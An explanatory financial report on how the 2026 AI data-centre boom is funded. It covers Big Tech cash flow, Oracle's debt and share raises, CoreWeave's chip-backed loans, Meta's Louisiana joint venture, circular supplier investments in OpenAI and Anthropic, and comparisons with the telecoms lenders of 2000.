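On the estimate above, Azure's other customers were spending about $20 billion a year more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone is worth $60 billion a year. At Azure's recent pace of growth, other customers would take about three years to replace a contract of that size, assuming they needed no new capacity anywhere else in the meantime.

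## Where does the money to build come from?

Until 2025, the largest technology companies paid for their data centres mostly with cash from their businesses. By the third quarter of 2026, that cash no longer covered the cost at Amazon, Alphabet or Meta. The rest has to come from savings, lenders, new shareholders, landlords and suppliers.

Fitzgerald calculates that the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta fell 70%, from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. The total for the year to June 2026 was still $150.6 billion. The year to September 2026 drops the third quarter of 2025 and adds the third quarter of 2026, so free cash flow must have been $88 billion lower in the later quarter.

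Amazon has the largest shortfall, at $61.8 billion, according to figures from the research firm GlobalData cited by Gibson (2026) in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence*. Alphabet has a shortfall of $4.8 billion, while Meta has a surplus of $13.8 billion. These three figures apparently cover the first nine months of 2026. Microsoft's surplus of $18.6 billion, down 27% from a year earlier, appears to cover the third quarter alone.

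Alphabet's free cash flow fell from about $10 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to minus $5.8 billion in the second and minus $9.1 billion in the third. Data-centre spending was one cause, but in the third quarter Alphabet also bought inventory for the TPU systems it sells and paid a European Commission fine.

A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. Alphabet's operations brought in $127.1 billion in the nine months, slightly less than its capex of $132 billion, and it could close the gap by building a little less. Amazon's executives told investors, "We can fund this plan." But free cash flow is measured before dividends and share buybacks, so a company that wants to keep paying for those needs more outside money than the figure suggests. Oracle and the specialist AI clouds have far smaller businesses to draw on and depend much more on outside money.

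### Bonds and new shares

A company that sells a bond borrows a fixed sum, pays interest every year and repays the sum on a set date. Most bonds from large technology companies are unsecured, so lenders rely on the whole company's profits and have no claim on a particular data centre. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to a Reuters report on the Bank of England's November review of financial risks. That is about two-fifths of the capex that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned for the year, though the two groups of companies may differ.

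The interest rate on a bond has two parts: the rate the US government pays for the same period, and a spread, the extra that lenders want for the risk that the company will not repay. Oracle's $10 billion sale on 2 November 2026 shows how much that extra can change within a year. Ehsan (2026), in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*, compares its spreads with those on the $25 billion of bonds that Oracle sold in February:

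| Repayment due | Sum | Interest rate | Spread in November | Spread in February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.0 billion | 7.00% | 2.40 points | 0.95 points |
| 2031 | $1.75 billion | 7.45% | 2.75 points | 1.15 points |
| 2033 | $2.25 billion | 7.85% | 3.05 points | 1.30 points |
| 2037 (2036 in February) | $2.5 billion | 8.00% | 3.10 points | 1.45 points |
| 2046 | $1.5 billion | 8.65% | 3.35 points | 1.70 points |

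Oracle will pay about $777 million a year in interest on the new bonds, about $160 million more than it would have paid at February's spreads. Some of the increase may reflect lenders' worries about AI borrowers in general, but 1.6 percentage points is a large increase for a company still rated investment grade, the category that cautious lenders accept.

A company never has to repay money it raises by selling new shares, but each existing share then carries a smaller claim on future profits. On the same day as the bond sale, Oracle sold 86.2 million new shares at $116 each, increasing its share count by almost 3%. The price was 11.2% below the previous Friday's close, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026), and Oracle received about $9.9 billion after fees. It had already sold $20 billion of shares over the summer through an at-the-market programme,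 in which a company sells shares gradually at the current market price. Alphabet, though very profitable, also sold new shares in 2026.

### Oracle's $70 billion year

Oracle needs outside money because it is building much faster than its existing business can fund. Its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in the year to May 2026, and Ehsan puts its total debt at $169 billion. In March, S&P Global analyst Melissa Otto put Oracle's debt at three to four times its equity and called that "pretty significant leverage" (Fortune, 2026).

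In February, Oracle (2026) announced that it would raise $45–50 billion during the calendar year, about half from shares and half from a single bond sale. It did not expect to sell any more bonds in 2026. By November it had raised about $70 billion:

- $25 billion from the February bonds
- about $5 billion of equity before June, probably from preferred shares that later convert into ordinary ones
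- $20 billion from the summer share programme
- $20 billion from the November shares and bonds

The second bond sale therefore departed from the February plan. It was less surprising in light of Oracle's June results, when the company said it planned to raise about $40 billion in the financial year to May 2027. The summer and November sales together total exactly $40 billion.

On 28 October Oracle told investors that it would raise no more than $20 billion of additional capital through its 2030 financial year, and its shares rose almost 11% that day. On 2 November it filed to raise the full amount, and by the close its shares had fallen 17.5% from their level on 28 October. Hess (2026), in *Oracle to sell US$20 billion in stocks and bonds*, takes the drop after the filing as a sign that investors are growing wary of cloud companies' debts. The wider bond spreads are better evidence of this,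 because more than half of the 17.5% fall came before the filing.

Using the whole $20 billion allowance at once was consistent with Oracle's promise. Hilary Maxson, its finance chief, had called that sum "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle". Raising it early protects Oracle if lenders become more cautious in 2027, but leaves no room under the cap for a delay or a cost overrun. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026) reports that Oracle expects capital spending to peak in this financial year and the next.

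The cap is also limited to money raised in the capital markets through new shares and bonds, and it excludes bonds issued to refinance older ones. For every $10 billion that Oracle has to refinance, borrowing at November's spreads would cost it about $160 million a year more than at February's.

#### Money from suppliers and customers

Oracle also relies on three sources outside the cap. With vendor financing, a supplier delivers equipment and lets Oracle pay later. Some customers bring their own chips, which Oracle houses and runs. Others pay for computing before Oracle delivers it. In its June results, Oracle reported about $75 billion of hardware that customers had prepaid for or would supply themselves.

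In the three months to August 2026, Oracle (2026) reported $23 billion of cash from operations on revenue of $19.3 billion. A company can't normally collect more cash from its operations than it earns in revenue, so customers must have paid early, or Oracle must have put off paying suppliers, or both. Even so, its free cash flow was about minus $5 billion, because it spent about $28 billion on capex.

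Prepayments reduce what Oracle has to borrow, but they leave it with less cash coming in later. If a customer pays in 2026 for computing that Oracle delivers in 2028, Oracle will record the revenue in 2028 but receive no cash for it that year. It will still have to pay for electricity and staff. Vendor financing also reduces the cash available in later years, because it postpones bills.

#### What "fully funded" means

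On 20 November, Oracle said it had all the money it needed for the OpenAI contract and was "fully funded for this investment cycle". Dina reports that Oracle posted the statement a minute after the stock market closed and dismissed in advance any media reports to the contrary. Oracle did not name those reports, but it stressed that its private talks with vendors were "just additional options", so it was probably expecting a story that it needed more credit from suppliers. Its shares rose by up to 3.3% in after-hours trading.

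The rating agencies broadly support Oracle's account, with varying confidence. Fitch rates Oracle BBB with a stable outlook and expects no further large capital raise in the period its rating covers. Moody's has an equivalent rating but a negative outlook. S&P rates Oracle BBB-, the lowest investment grade and one notch above junk. If S&P downgraded Oracle, some funds could no longer buy its bonds, and refinancing its debt would become more expensive.

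"Fully funded" therefore means that Oracle has arranged the money to build, if its costs and schedule hold and its suppliers and customers provide what they have agreed to, but it still has to earn that money back. Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of its 2028 financial year (December 2027 to May 2028) and to exceed $30 billion the following year. At its October investor day, Oracle (2026) forecast revenue of at least $225 billion for the year to May 2030, compared with $67.4 billion in the year to May 2026. If OpenAI pays Oracle $60 billion a year by then, as PitchBook reports, those payments will make up about 38% of the increase. Oracle's November statement responded to doubts about whether it can pay for OpenAI's data centres, but investors also have reason to ask whether OpenAI can make its payments.

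### Loans secured on chips

Specialist AI clouds can't borrow on the strength of an advertising or software business, so they offer lenders their chips and customer contracts as security. CoreWeave uses delayed-draw term loans, in which lenders commit a maximum sum and CoreWeave borrows it in stages as it buys equipment for a particular customer. When the customer pays, the lenders receive their share before CoreWeave can use the cash elsewhere.

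In *CoreWeave*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) describes an $8.5 billion loan of this kind from March 2026, reportedly secured on contracts with Meta. CoreWeave's next loan, of about $4.5 billion, would also be secured on chips and a Meta contract. CoreWeave told investors that this loan would cover more than 90% of the capital spending involved and cost 7–7.5% a year. That is close to what Oracle agreed to pay in November on bonds due in 2029 and 2031, although Oracle is a much larger and older company. Lenders seem to find Meta's promise to pay, together with a claim on the chips, about as reassuring as Oracle's whole business.

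How much CoreWeave can borrow depends on who its customer is. One of its older loans advances 90% against one class of contracts, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% against another, reportedly OpenAI's. If those percentages apply to the cost of the equipment, CoreWeave must supply $100 million itself for every $1 billion it spends on serving Microsoft, and $250 million for every $1 billion on serving OpenAI. Another loan mentions OpenAI in its cash trap, a clause that can hold cash back for the lenders when something goes wrong.

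Even a loan that relies on Meta's credit carries some of CoreWeave's risk. Meta has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers the computing power, so a late building or faulty equipment could interrupt the payments. The chips are also weaker collateral than a building because their resale value falls quickly.

### Long leases and supplier credit

A cloud provider or model developer can lease a data centre instead of raising the money to build one. The landlord borrows the money, and lenders mainly assess the tenant's ability to pay, since the rent will repay them. A long lease to a company like Alphabet or Meta is often enough for the landlord to get a loan. OpenAI is younger and loses money, so lenders may also want a guarantee from a richer company.

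Nvidia, a supplier, backs OpenAI's 20-year lease in Ohio with a residual value guarantee of up to $105 billion. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars, puts the cost of the whole project at more than US$500 billion. In return for taking the risk, Nvidia helps secure a very large buyer for its chips.

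Ordinary supplier credit is simpler. The supplier delivers now and waits for payment, as Oracle's vendors do. In both cases the supplier takes on some of its customer's risk to make a sale. Some suppliers have also bought shares in the model developers.

### Inside Meta's Louisiana vehicle

Private credit funds raise money from investors such as pension funds and insurers, and lend it in deals negotiated directly with borrowers. The best-known deal of this kind in the AI boom financed Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta could have paid for the campus alone, but it set up a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private-credit firm. The campus was expected to cost about $27 billion, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025).

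The money moves in five steps:

1. Blue Owl's funds take 80% of the project and Meta keeps 20%. Each side pays its share of the building costs.
2. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor borrows most of the money by selling bonds privately. PIMCO, a large bond investor, was the main buyer, and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought more than $3 billion, as Fortune (2025) reports.
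3. Meta manages construction and then runs the property.
4. When the buildings are ready, from 2029, Meta rents all of them.
5. The rent pays the interest on the bonds and gradually repays them. Blue Owl's investors earn their return from what is left.

*Study*, from the investment newsletter findvalue23, puts the bond at $27.3 billion with an interest rate of 6.58%. That is about $5.7 billion more than Blue Owl's 80% share of the cost, which would be about $21.6 billion. The extra money probably covers interest until Meta starts paying rent, since interest on the whole bond is about $1.8 billion a year and construction takes more than three years.

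#### Who guarantees what

Beignet is the borrower, but much of the risk stays with Meta. According to findvalue23, Meta pays any construction costs above 105% of the budget, so on a $27 billion budget the owners would share the first $1.35 billion of an overrun. If construction runs late, Meta must still pay the full rent and gets credits back over time. Earthjustice, an environmental-law group that opposes the arrangement, says in its *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms* that Meta itself guarantees the rent.

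Meta's most important guarantee to the venture covers the campus's residual value for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost too much value, Meta makes a cash payment, up to a cap. The guarantee makes up for Meta's short leases, which run for only four years at first, with options to extend. Leases on data centres of this size are typically no shorter than ten years, according to Bisnow, a property news site.

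S&P rated the bonds A+ because of these promises, one level below Meta's own rating. The bonds still cost more than borrowing directly. findvalue23 compares their 6.58% with 5.44% on Meta bonds due in 2053 and estimates the extra cost at about $6.5 billion over 24 years. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that Beignet repays nothing until the end. The price of the bonds rose by about 10% after the sale, so buyers would probably have accepted a lower rate.

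#### What appears on Meta's balance sheet

The $27.3 billion bond does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Meta records its 20% stake as an investment. Until the handover, it reports the rent only in its footnote on leases that have not yet started. At the handover, it records a debt for the first four years of rent, plus any extension it is reasonably certain to use. It adds an amount for the residual value guarantee only if it expects to pay under it.

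If the rent just covered the bond's interest and repayment in equal instalments over 20 years, it would be about $2.5 billion a year. If Meta counted only the first four years of rent and discounted it at 5.44%, it would record a debt of about $9 billion, a third of what Beignet owes.

Under US accounting rules, a company must put a vehicle like this on its own balance sheet if it both controls the activities that most affect the vehicle's results and bears a significant part of its gains or losses. Whether Meta meets both tests is a matter of judgement. Data Center Frontier's *Meta's $27B Hyperion Campus* says that the venture keeps the project largely off Meta's balance sheet, while Meta keeps the development and management roles. Meta has also guaranteed a large part of the value. A lender estimating how much Meta could owe should therefore include the guarantee, whether or not the venture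 is on Meta's balance sheet.

#### What happens if Meta leaves

Meta can leave at the end of any four-year term. According to Earthjustice, Beignet then sells the campus, repays its bondholders first, and then repays Blue Owl's investment with a profit. If the sale doesn't raise enough for both, Meta pays the difference. Earthjustice doesn't mention a limit on this payment, but Meta announced that it is capped, so Blue Owl and the bondholders could lose money if the shortfall exceeds the cap.

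Take invented figures for a departure after eight years. Bondholders are still owed $20 billion, Blue Owl is due $4 billion and the campus sells for $12 billion, which leaves a gap of $12 billion:

| Meta's cap | Meta pays | Bondholders receive | Blue Owl receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | $12 billion | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |
| $6 billion | $6 billion | $18 billion | Nothing |

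Leaving could therefore be expensive for Meta, especially if demand for AI data centres has collapsed, which is when Meta would most want to leave. If a new tenant were willing to take over the campus, Meta could leave at little or no cost. The guarantee ends after 16 years, in about 2045. If the bonds run until 2049, as findvalue23 assumes, investors will not have the guarantee for the last four years, though Beignet should have repaid much of the debt by then.

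Electricity is a separate risk. Beignet owns a company called Laidley, which Earthjustice says is the only party to the power contract with the local utility, Entergy Louisiana. Earthjustice has asked the state's regulator to investigate the new ownership and review Entergy's decisions.

Meta has since used the same design in Texas. *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BlackRock would own 80% of that project and lead a $12 billion debt sale. *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Meta raised its planned investment in the Louisiana campus to more than $50 billion in July 2026. The original $27 billion may now cover only about half of that.

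### The vehicle that buys chips for Anthropic

In the spring of 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were looking for lenders to a vehicle that would buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, collects the reported terms, and they resemble Meta's deal in outline:

| | Meta in Louisiana | Chips for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the vehicle pays for | A data-centre campus | TPU chips, reportedly for sites in four states |
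| Debt | $27.3 billion | About $36 billion |
| User | Meta | Anthropic |
| Lease | Four years, renewable | Probably five years, like Anthropic's other chip leases |
| Who supports the resale value | Meta, up to a cap | Broadcom, for the senior notes only |
| Sale of the debt | Completed in October 2025 | Not confirmed by 3 June 2026 |

The vehicle would borrow about $6 billion through A1 notes, $25 billion through A2 notes and $4.5 billion through B notes. Broadcom would support the chips' resale value for the senior A1 and A2 notes. B notes normally rank behind A notes, so the B lenders would lose money first if Anthropic stopped paying and the chips sold for less than the debt. But the B notes make up only about an eighth of the debt, so they give the A lenders little protection against a fall in the value of the chips, which can lose much of their value in a few years.

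Apollo and Blackstone aimed to close the deal in the first week of June, but Smalera found no public confirmation by the evening of 3 June that they had. Anthropic's prospectus later listed $125.2 billion of five-year chip leases, more than three times the size of this vehicle, so this deal or a replacement probably went ahead. But that total doesn't show the vehicle's final size, what its lenders earn or how much Broadcom agreed to cover.

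The biggest difference between the two deals is who supports the resale value. In Louisiana it is Meta, which uses the campus and has a large advertising business to pay with. In the chip deal it is Broadcom, a supplier. Used TPUs would probably lose value fastest if demand for AI computing fell or a rival produced much better chips. Either would also hurt Broadcom's sales, so lenders might need its support when it is least able to pay.

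## What happens when suppliers invest in their own customers?

Broadcom and Nvidia have backed leases for their customers. Nvidia and several cloud providers have also bought shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that spends the money, or a similar sum, on the supplier's products.

AI suppliers commonly invest in their own customers. A 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found 972 investment relationships between AI companies from 2021 to 2025 (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, *Circular relationships among AI firms*). In 16.1% of deals between AI companies, accounting for 46.4% of deal value, an investor also traded with the company it funded, usually as its supplier. The share by value is probably too high, because it includes the whole of a funding round even if only one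 of the investors trades with the company.

### Following $10 billion around the circle

In a hypothetical example, a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in a model developer. The developer uses the money to rent computing from a cloud provider for five years, at $2 billion a year. To serve the developer, the provider buys $7 billion of chips, which cost the chipmaker $1.75 billion to make, and spends $0.3 billion a year on electricity and staff. The table shows the first year in billions of dollars, before tax, assuming the developer has no customers yet.

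| Company | Change in cash | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | −4.75 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Cloud provider | −5.3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Developer | +8 | 0 | −2 |

The chipmaker reports a profit of $5.25 billion in a year when it paid out $4.75 billion more than it took in. This breaks no accounting rule, because the $10 billion bought shares, which are an asset rather than an expense, and the chips were an ordinary sale. The chipmaker and the cloud provider together report $9 billion of revenue, although nobody outside this circle of companies has paid anything yet.

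Suppose outside customers then pay the developer $15 billion over the five years. If we ignore its other costs, the developer ends the contract with $15 billion in cash and can order more computing without another investment. The chipmaker keeps its profit on the chips and owns part of a growing company.

If no customers appear, the developer runs out of money at the end of the contract and its shares become worthless. The chipmaker writes off its $10 billion investment, which turns its $5.25 billion profit into a $4.75 billion loss, equal to the cash it has lost. In effect, it has given away chips that cost $1.75 billion to make and paid the cloud provider $3 billion to house and run them. Circular financing lets the chipmaker report its profit early and any loss late, but the investment pays off only if the developer finds outside customers.

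### What the suppliers have paid

The real investments are harder to follow because announcements often combine cash and sums that depend on later events in a single total. The table lists the two separately, alongside the developer's purchases from the same supplier.

| Investor and developer | Paid, or promised without milestones | Conditional or still to come | Contracted purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
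| Microsoft, OpenAI | About $13 billion | – | $250 billion |
| Amazon, OpenAI | $15 billion | $35 billion | $138 billion |
| Nvidia, OpenAI | $30 billion | – | No published sum |
| Amazon, Anthropic | $13 billion | Up to $20 billion | At least $110.0 billion |
| Google, Anthropic | About $13 billion | $30 billion | At least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft, Anthropic | – | Up to $5 billion, partly paid | At least $44.9 billion |
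| Nvidia, Anthropic | – | Up to $10 billion, partly paid | No published sum |

#### Nvidia and OpenAI

Under the September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia would have invested up to $100 billion in OpenAI, roughly in step with OpenAI's need for Nvidia's systems (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia left the investment out of its $500 billion forecast of data-centre orders, although many newspapers treated the plan as a completed deal. In February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the money was "never a commitment" (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says*, 2026).

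Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI instead. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) reports that the investment did not depend on deployment milestones, although OpenAI made binding commitments to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. The investment was part of a funding round that closed in March 2026 with $122 billion of committed capital and valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Amazon promised $50 billion in the same round, with $15 billion up front and the rest subject to conditions.

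The guarantee of up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus brings Nvidia's possible support for OpenAI to as much as $135 billion, more than the original plan. The guarantee may never cost Nvidia anything, though. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that Nvidia pays only if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up a missed payment. The guarantee takes effect as each lease begins, so it covers little or nothing while the buildings are unfinished, and it shrinks over 20 years.

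#### AMD's warrants

AMD, Nvidia's main rival, pays its customer OpenAI in AMD shares. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in blocks as it deploys six gigawatts of AMD chips, starting with the first gigawatt, planned for late 2026. The blocks also depend on AMD's share price, and the last one requires a price of $600, compared with about $165 just before the announcement.

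At $600 a share, the full set of warrants would be worth $96 billion. PitchBook put the cost of the six gigawatts at $90 billion, so OpenAI could in principle recover everything it spent on the chips by selling the shares. AMD's other shareholders would bear the cost, since each would own a smaller part of the company, but the price of their shares would also have more than tripled.

Accountants treat warrants given to a customer as a discount, so AMD must subtract the warrants' value from the revenue it reports on the chips. Nvidia bought its OpenAI shares in a funding round alongside other investors, so it makes no such deduction, and its reported revenue will not reflect the cost of winning its customer.

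#### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and committed about $13 billion in total, of which it had paid $11.6 billion by September 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised itself as a more conventional company, leaving Microsoft with a stake of about 27%, then worth roughly $135 billion. At the same time, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

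#### The investors in Anthropic

Amazon and Google are large shareholders in Anthropic and also its largest contracted cloud suppliers. Amazon invested about $8 billion in instalments from 2023 and another $5 billion in the spring of 2026, and may invest up to $20 billion more, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Google invested about $3 billion before 2026. In April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion payable at once and $30 billion dependent on milestones. Google owns about 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents, and its contract with Anthropic caps the stake at 15%.

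In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia promised up to $10 billion. They paid part of this in Anthropic's February 2026 funding round.

### How a developer's valuation becomes its supplier's profit

A company that owns shares in a private business can usually keep them in its accounts at cost until another investor buys similar shares at a different price. It then has to revalue its stake and include the change in its profit. If a supplier pays $1 billion for a stake and the next investors pay twice as much per share, the supplier reports a $1 billion gain without receiving any cash.

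Amazon's second quarter of 2026 is the clearest example. Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion, more than three times the $18.2 billion of a year earlier. Its pre-tax income included $53.4 billion from outside its operations, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, whose valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May. All of Amazon's operations, including retail and cloud, earned $27.5 billion before tax. At a tax rate of about 22%, the outside income added roughly $42 billion to net income. Without it, net income would have been about $21 billion, 15% more than a year earlier.

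The effect can also make a good quarter look poor. In the third quarter, AWS's operating income rose 55%, but Amazon's net income fell 2.4% to $20.69 billion. Amazon attributed the decline to a $9.5 billion gain from its investment in Anthropic that had raised the previous year's figure, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

Alphabet's gains were larger but are harder to trace to particular companies. In the second quarter of 2026, gains on shares it owned added $77.1 billion after tax to its net income and accounted for $6.26 of its $9.11 earnings per share. One Fortune report attributes most of the gains to Anthropic and SpaceX together but gives no figure for either. Another Fortune report says the gains came mostly from SpaceX, which went public in June.

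Microsoft usually records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss instead of revaluing its stake, because it owns enough to have significant influence over the company. A rise in a developer's valuation can therefore lift Amazon's profit immediately but leave Microsoft's almost unchanged. OpenAI's losses cut Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and OpenAI's reorganisation added $7.6 billion in the following quarter.

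These gains can turn into losses. Nolan reports estimates that Amazon's stake was worth $135–160 billion when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion. A 20% fall would cost Amazon $27–32 billion before tax, about as much as its operations earned in the second quarter. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so its shareholders will have to include changes in the share price in their quarterly results.

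### How much of the demand do suppliers fund?

Critics argue that orders are poor evidence of demand when the supplier has helped to pay for them. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Circular Financing Doesn’t End with Nvidia*, writes that a substantial part of the money Anthropic spends with Amazon and Alphabet comes directly or indirectly from them. By "indirectly" he means that their investments encouraged others to put money into Anthropic. He sees nothing wrong with a large company investing in a promising start-up that is also its customer.

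The main defence of suppliers investing in their own customers is that the investments are small compared with what those customers buy, and the contract figures support this. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have paid or firmly promised about $54 billion across the five supplier-developer pairs with published purchase totals. That is about 8% of the roughly $664 billion in matching purchase contracts. The share rises to 22% if the suppliers also pay every conditional sum. In both cases, the developers must find most of the money elsewhere.

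The suppliers' investments are also small compared with total spending on data centres. In 2026, suppliers put roughly $60–75 billion into the two developers, depending on how much Microsoft and Nvidia have paid of what they promised Anthropic. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites projections that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will spend more than $800 billion on capex that year. Even if all the supplier equity came back as orders for new equipment, it would pay for less than a tenth of that.

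However, these comparisons favour the defence, because the suppliers pay now while the developers' contracts run for up to ten years. OpenAI's suppliers provide a large part of its current cash. In 2026, Nvidia's $30 billion and Amazon's first $15 billion together came to almost as much as OpenAI's annualised revenue, which was approaching $50 billion that autumn. The two companies promised about two-thirds of the $122 billion round. SoftBank, which backs OpenAI's landlord in Ohio, promised another $30 billion, so 90% of the round came from companies that profit from OpenAI's spending. Without them, OpenAI would have had to find many more outside investors or order less.

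Anthropic depends less on its suppliers by the same measure. They invested $15–30 billion in it during 2026, which is 22–44% of its annualised revenue of $68 billion (based on third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion), compared with about 90% at OpenAI. Anthropic also raised money from public investors in November. Baker's claim was probably truer of Anthropic a few years ago, when it had little revenue, than in late 2026.

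#### Are the chips in use?

A supplier could inflate its sales by funding customers who leave its products idle. The shortage of computing capacity and the high prices of short-term rentals suggest that this is not happening on a large scale in 2026. But heavy use of chips doesn't prove that the demand will last, because a developer can keep its chips in use by spending investors' money to train models or to serve customers at a loss.

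Suppliers may also be better than outsiders at judging which customers will succeed. Frost and colleagues note that a supplier can see how heavily a customer uses its products and how quickly the business is growing. Nvidia's retreat from the $100 billion plan fits this argument, since Tech Times reports that some people at Nvidia had doubts about OpenAI's business model. The supplier also gains as a shareholder if a developer succeeds. Amazon reported gains of about $70 billion on Anthropic in the first half of 2026, including $16.8 billion in the first quarter. The total is more than five times what Amazon has paid for the shares.

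#### Losses that arrive together

The same shareholding concentrates risk, because a supplier could lose its investment as well as its sales if the customer failed. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose both a contract worth at least $110.0 billion in revenue and a large investment. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose chip orders and its $30 billion of OpenAI shares, and might have to pay under the Ohio guarantee.

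Large cloud companies and chip designers often both invest in smaller companies and provide guarantees for them, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese account of a November report by the US Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve warned that a downturn could therefore hurt the large companies much more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

Poor disclosure makes the risk harder to measure. According to Quartz (2026), the BIS warned in June 2026 that companies often reveal little about the terms of circular deals and that borrowers could pledge the same asset more than once. Anthropic's prospectus discloses its minimum payments, but outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's investors could withhold money if OpenAI bought less from them.

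Specialist AI clouds probably depend on Nvidia more than the largest technology companies do. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, and in 2025 it agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others, in an order initially worth $6.3 billion. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's revenue from AI clouds, industry and other businesses rose 195% to $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Revenue from the largest cloud companies was $60.1 billion, and the published growth rates imply it rose about 70%. Nvidia's sales are therefore growing fastest in the group that includes the customers most likely to need its help, though Nvidia doesn't publish how much of the $47.5 billion comes from companies it has funded.

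Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026. Baker expects demand for Nvidia's chips to fall sharply if Huang's successor is less willing to finance customers. Five days after the resignation, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, up from $115.8 billion. The forecast is weak evidence against Baker's prediction, because customers had probably placed most of those orders before Huang resigned and the quarter has an extra week.

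### The telecoms lenders of 2000

During the telecoms boom, equipment makers lent money to new telephone and internet companies, which used it to buy the lenders' equipment. By 2000, the American manufacturer Lucent had promised its customers about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. Canada's Nortel had extended about $3.1 billion and Cisco had promised about $2.4 billion, each equal to 10–13% of the company's revenue.

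Lucent's best-known borrower was Winstar, which sold wireless internet connections to offices. Lucent agreed in 1998 to lend Winstar up to $2 billion. In April 2001 it refused to lend any more, and Winstar filed for bankruptcy owing Lucent over $700 million. Lucent set aside more than $2 billion that financial year for bad debts and customer loans. The lost orders hurt Lucent more, as its revenue fell by more than half in two years.

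Nvidia's support for its customers may be larger than Lucent's was, relative to each company's size. *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026), an online map of the industry's deals, values Nvidia's equity stakes at $99 billion in July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year earlier. That is about a third of Nvidia's revenue of roughly $300 billion over those twelve months, not counting the Ohio guarantee. But the $99 billion includes gains in the shares' value, and some of the companies Nvidia has invested in may buy few chips. Tech Times put Nvidia's investments in AI companies at $40 billion for the early months of 2026, which is about 13% of the same revenue and closer to the proportion at Cisco.

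Nvidia's support also takes a different form, since it bought shares in OpenAI instead of lending it money. Winstar had to repay its loans on fixed dates, and it collapsed when it couldn't borrow more. OpenAI never has to repay Nvidia's $30 billion, so the investment can't push it into bankruptcy. But if OpenAI failed for other reasons, Nvidia would be paid only after every lender.

Nvidia can also absorb losses that Lucent could not. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October 2026, almost as much as it has invested in OpenAI. Its customers are using what they buy, whereas analysts estimated in the early 2000s that telephone companies were using less than 5% of their new American long-distance fibre.

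Nvidia's largest risk, like Lucent's, is losing orders. It has promised to buy $390 billion of supplies, up from $279 billion, to make the chips it expects to sell. That is almost four times the value of all its stakes in other companies, and Nvidia will owe much of it even if its customers order less.

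## Can the developers' revenue cover their computing bills?

Nvidia and the cloud providers will collect all the money they expect only if OpenAI and Anthropic find enough paying customers. Anthropic could pay the computing bills due by September 2027 even if its revenue stopped growing, mainly because it has more than $200 billion in cash and available credit. OpenAI spends more than twice what it earns, and its own forecasts imply that it will need at least another $100 billion of outside money by the end of 2030.

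### What the two companies earn and spend

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, latest quarter | $17.0 billion | Not published; at most about $12.5 billion |
| Annualised revenue | $81 billion (31 October 2026) | About $50 billion (end of November 2026) |
| Operating loss, latest quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | $3.45 billion (first half of 2026) | Minus $45 billion (projection for 2026) |
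| Compute cost, latest quarter | $9.9 billion | Not published |
| Reserves | $146.6 billion in September, then about $81 billion from its share sale | $130 billion |

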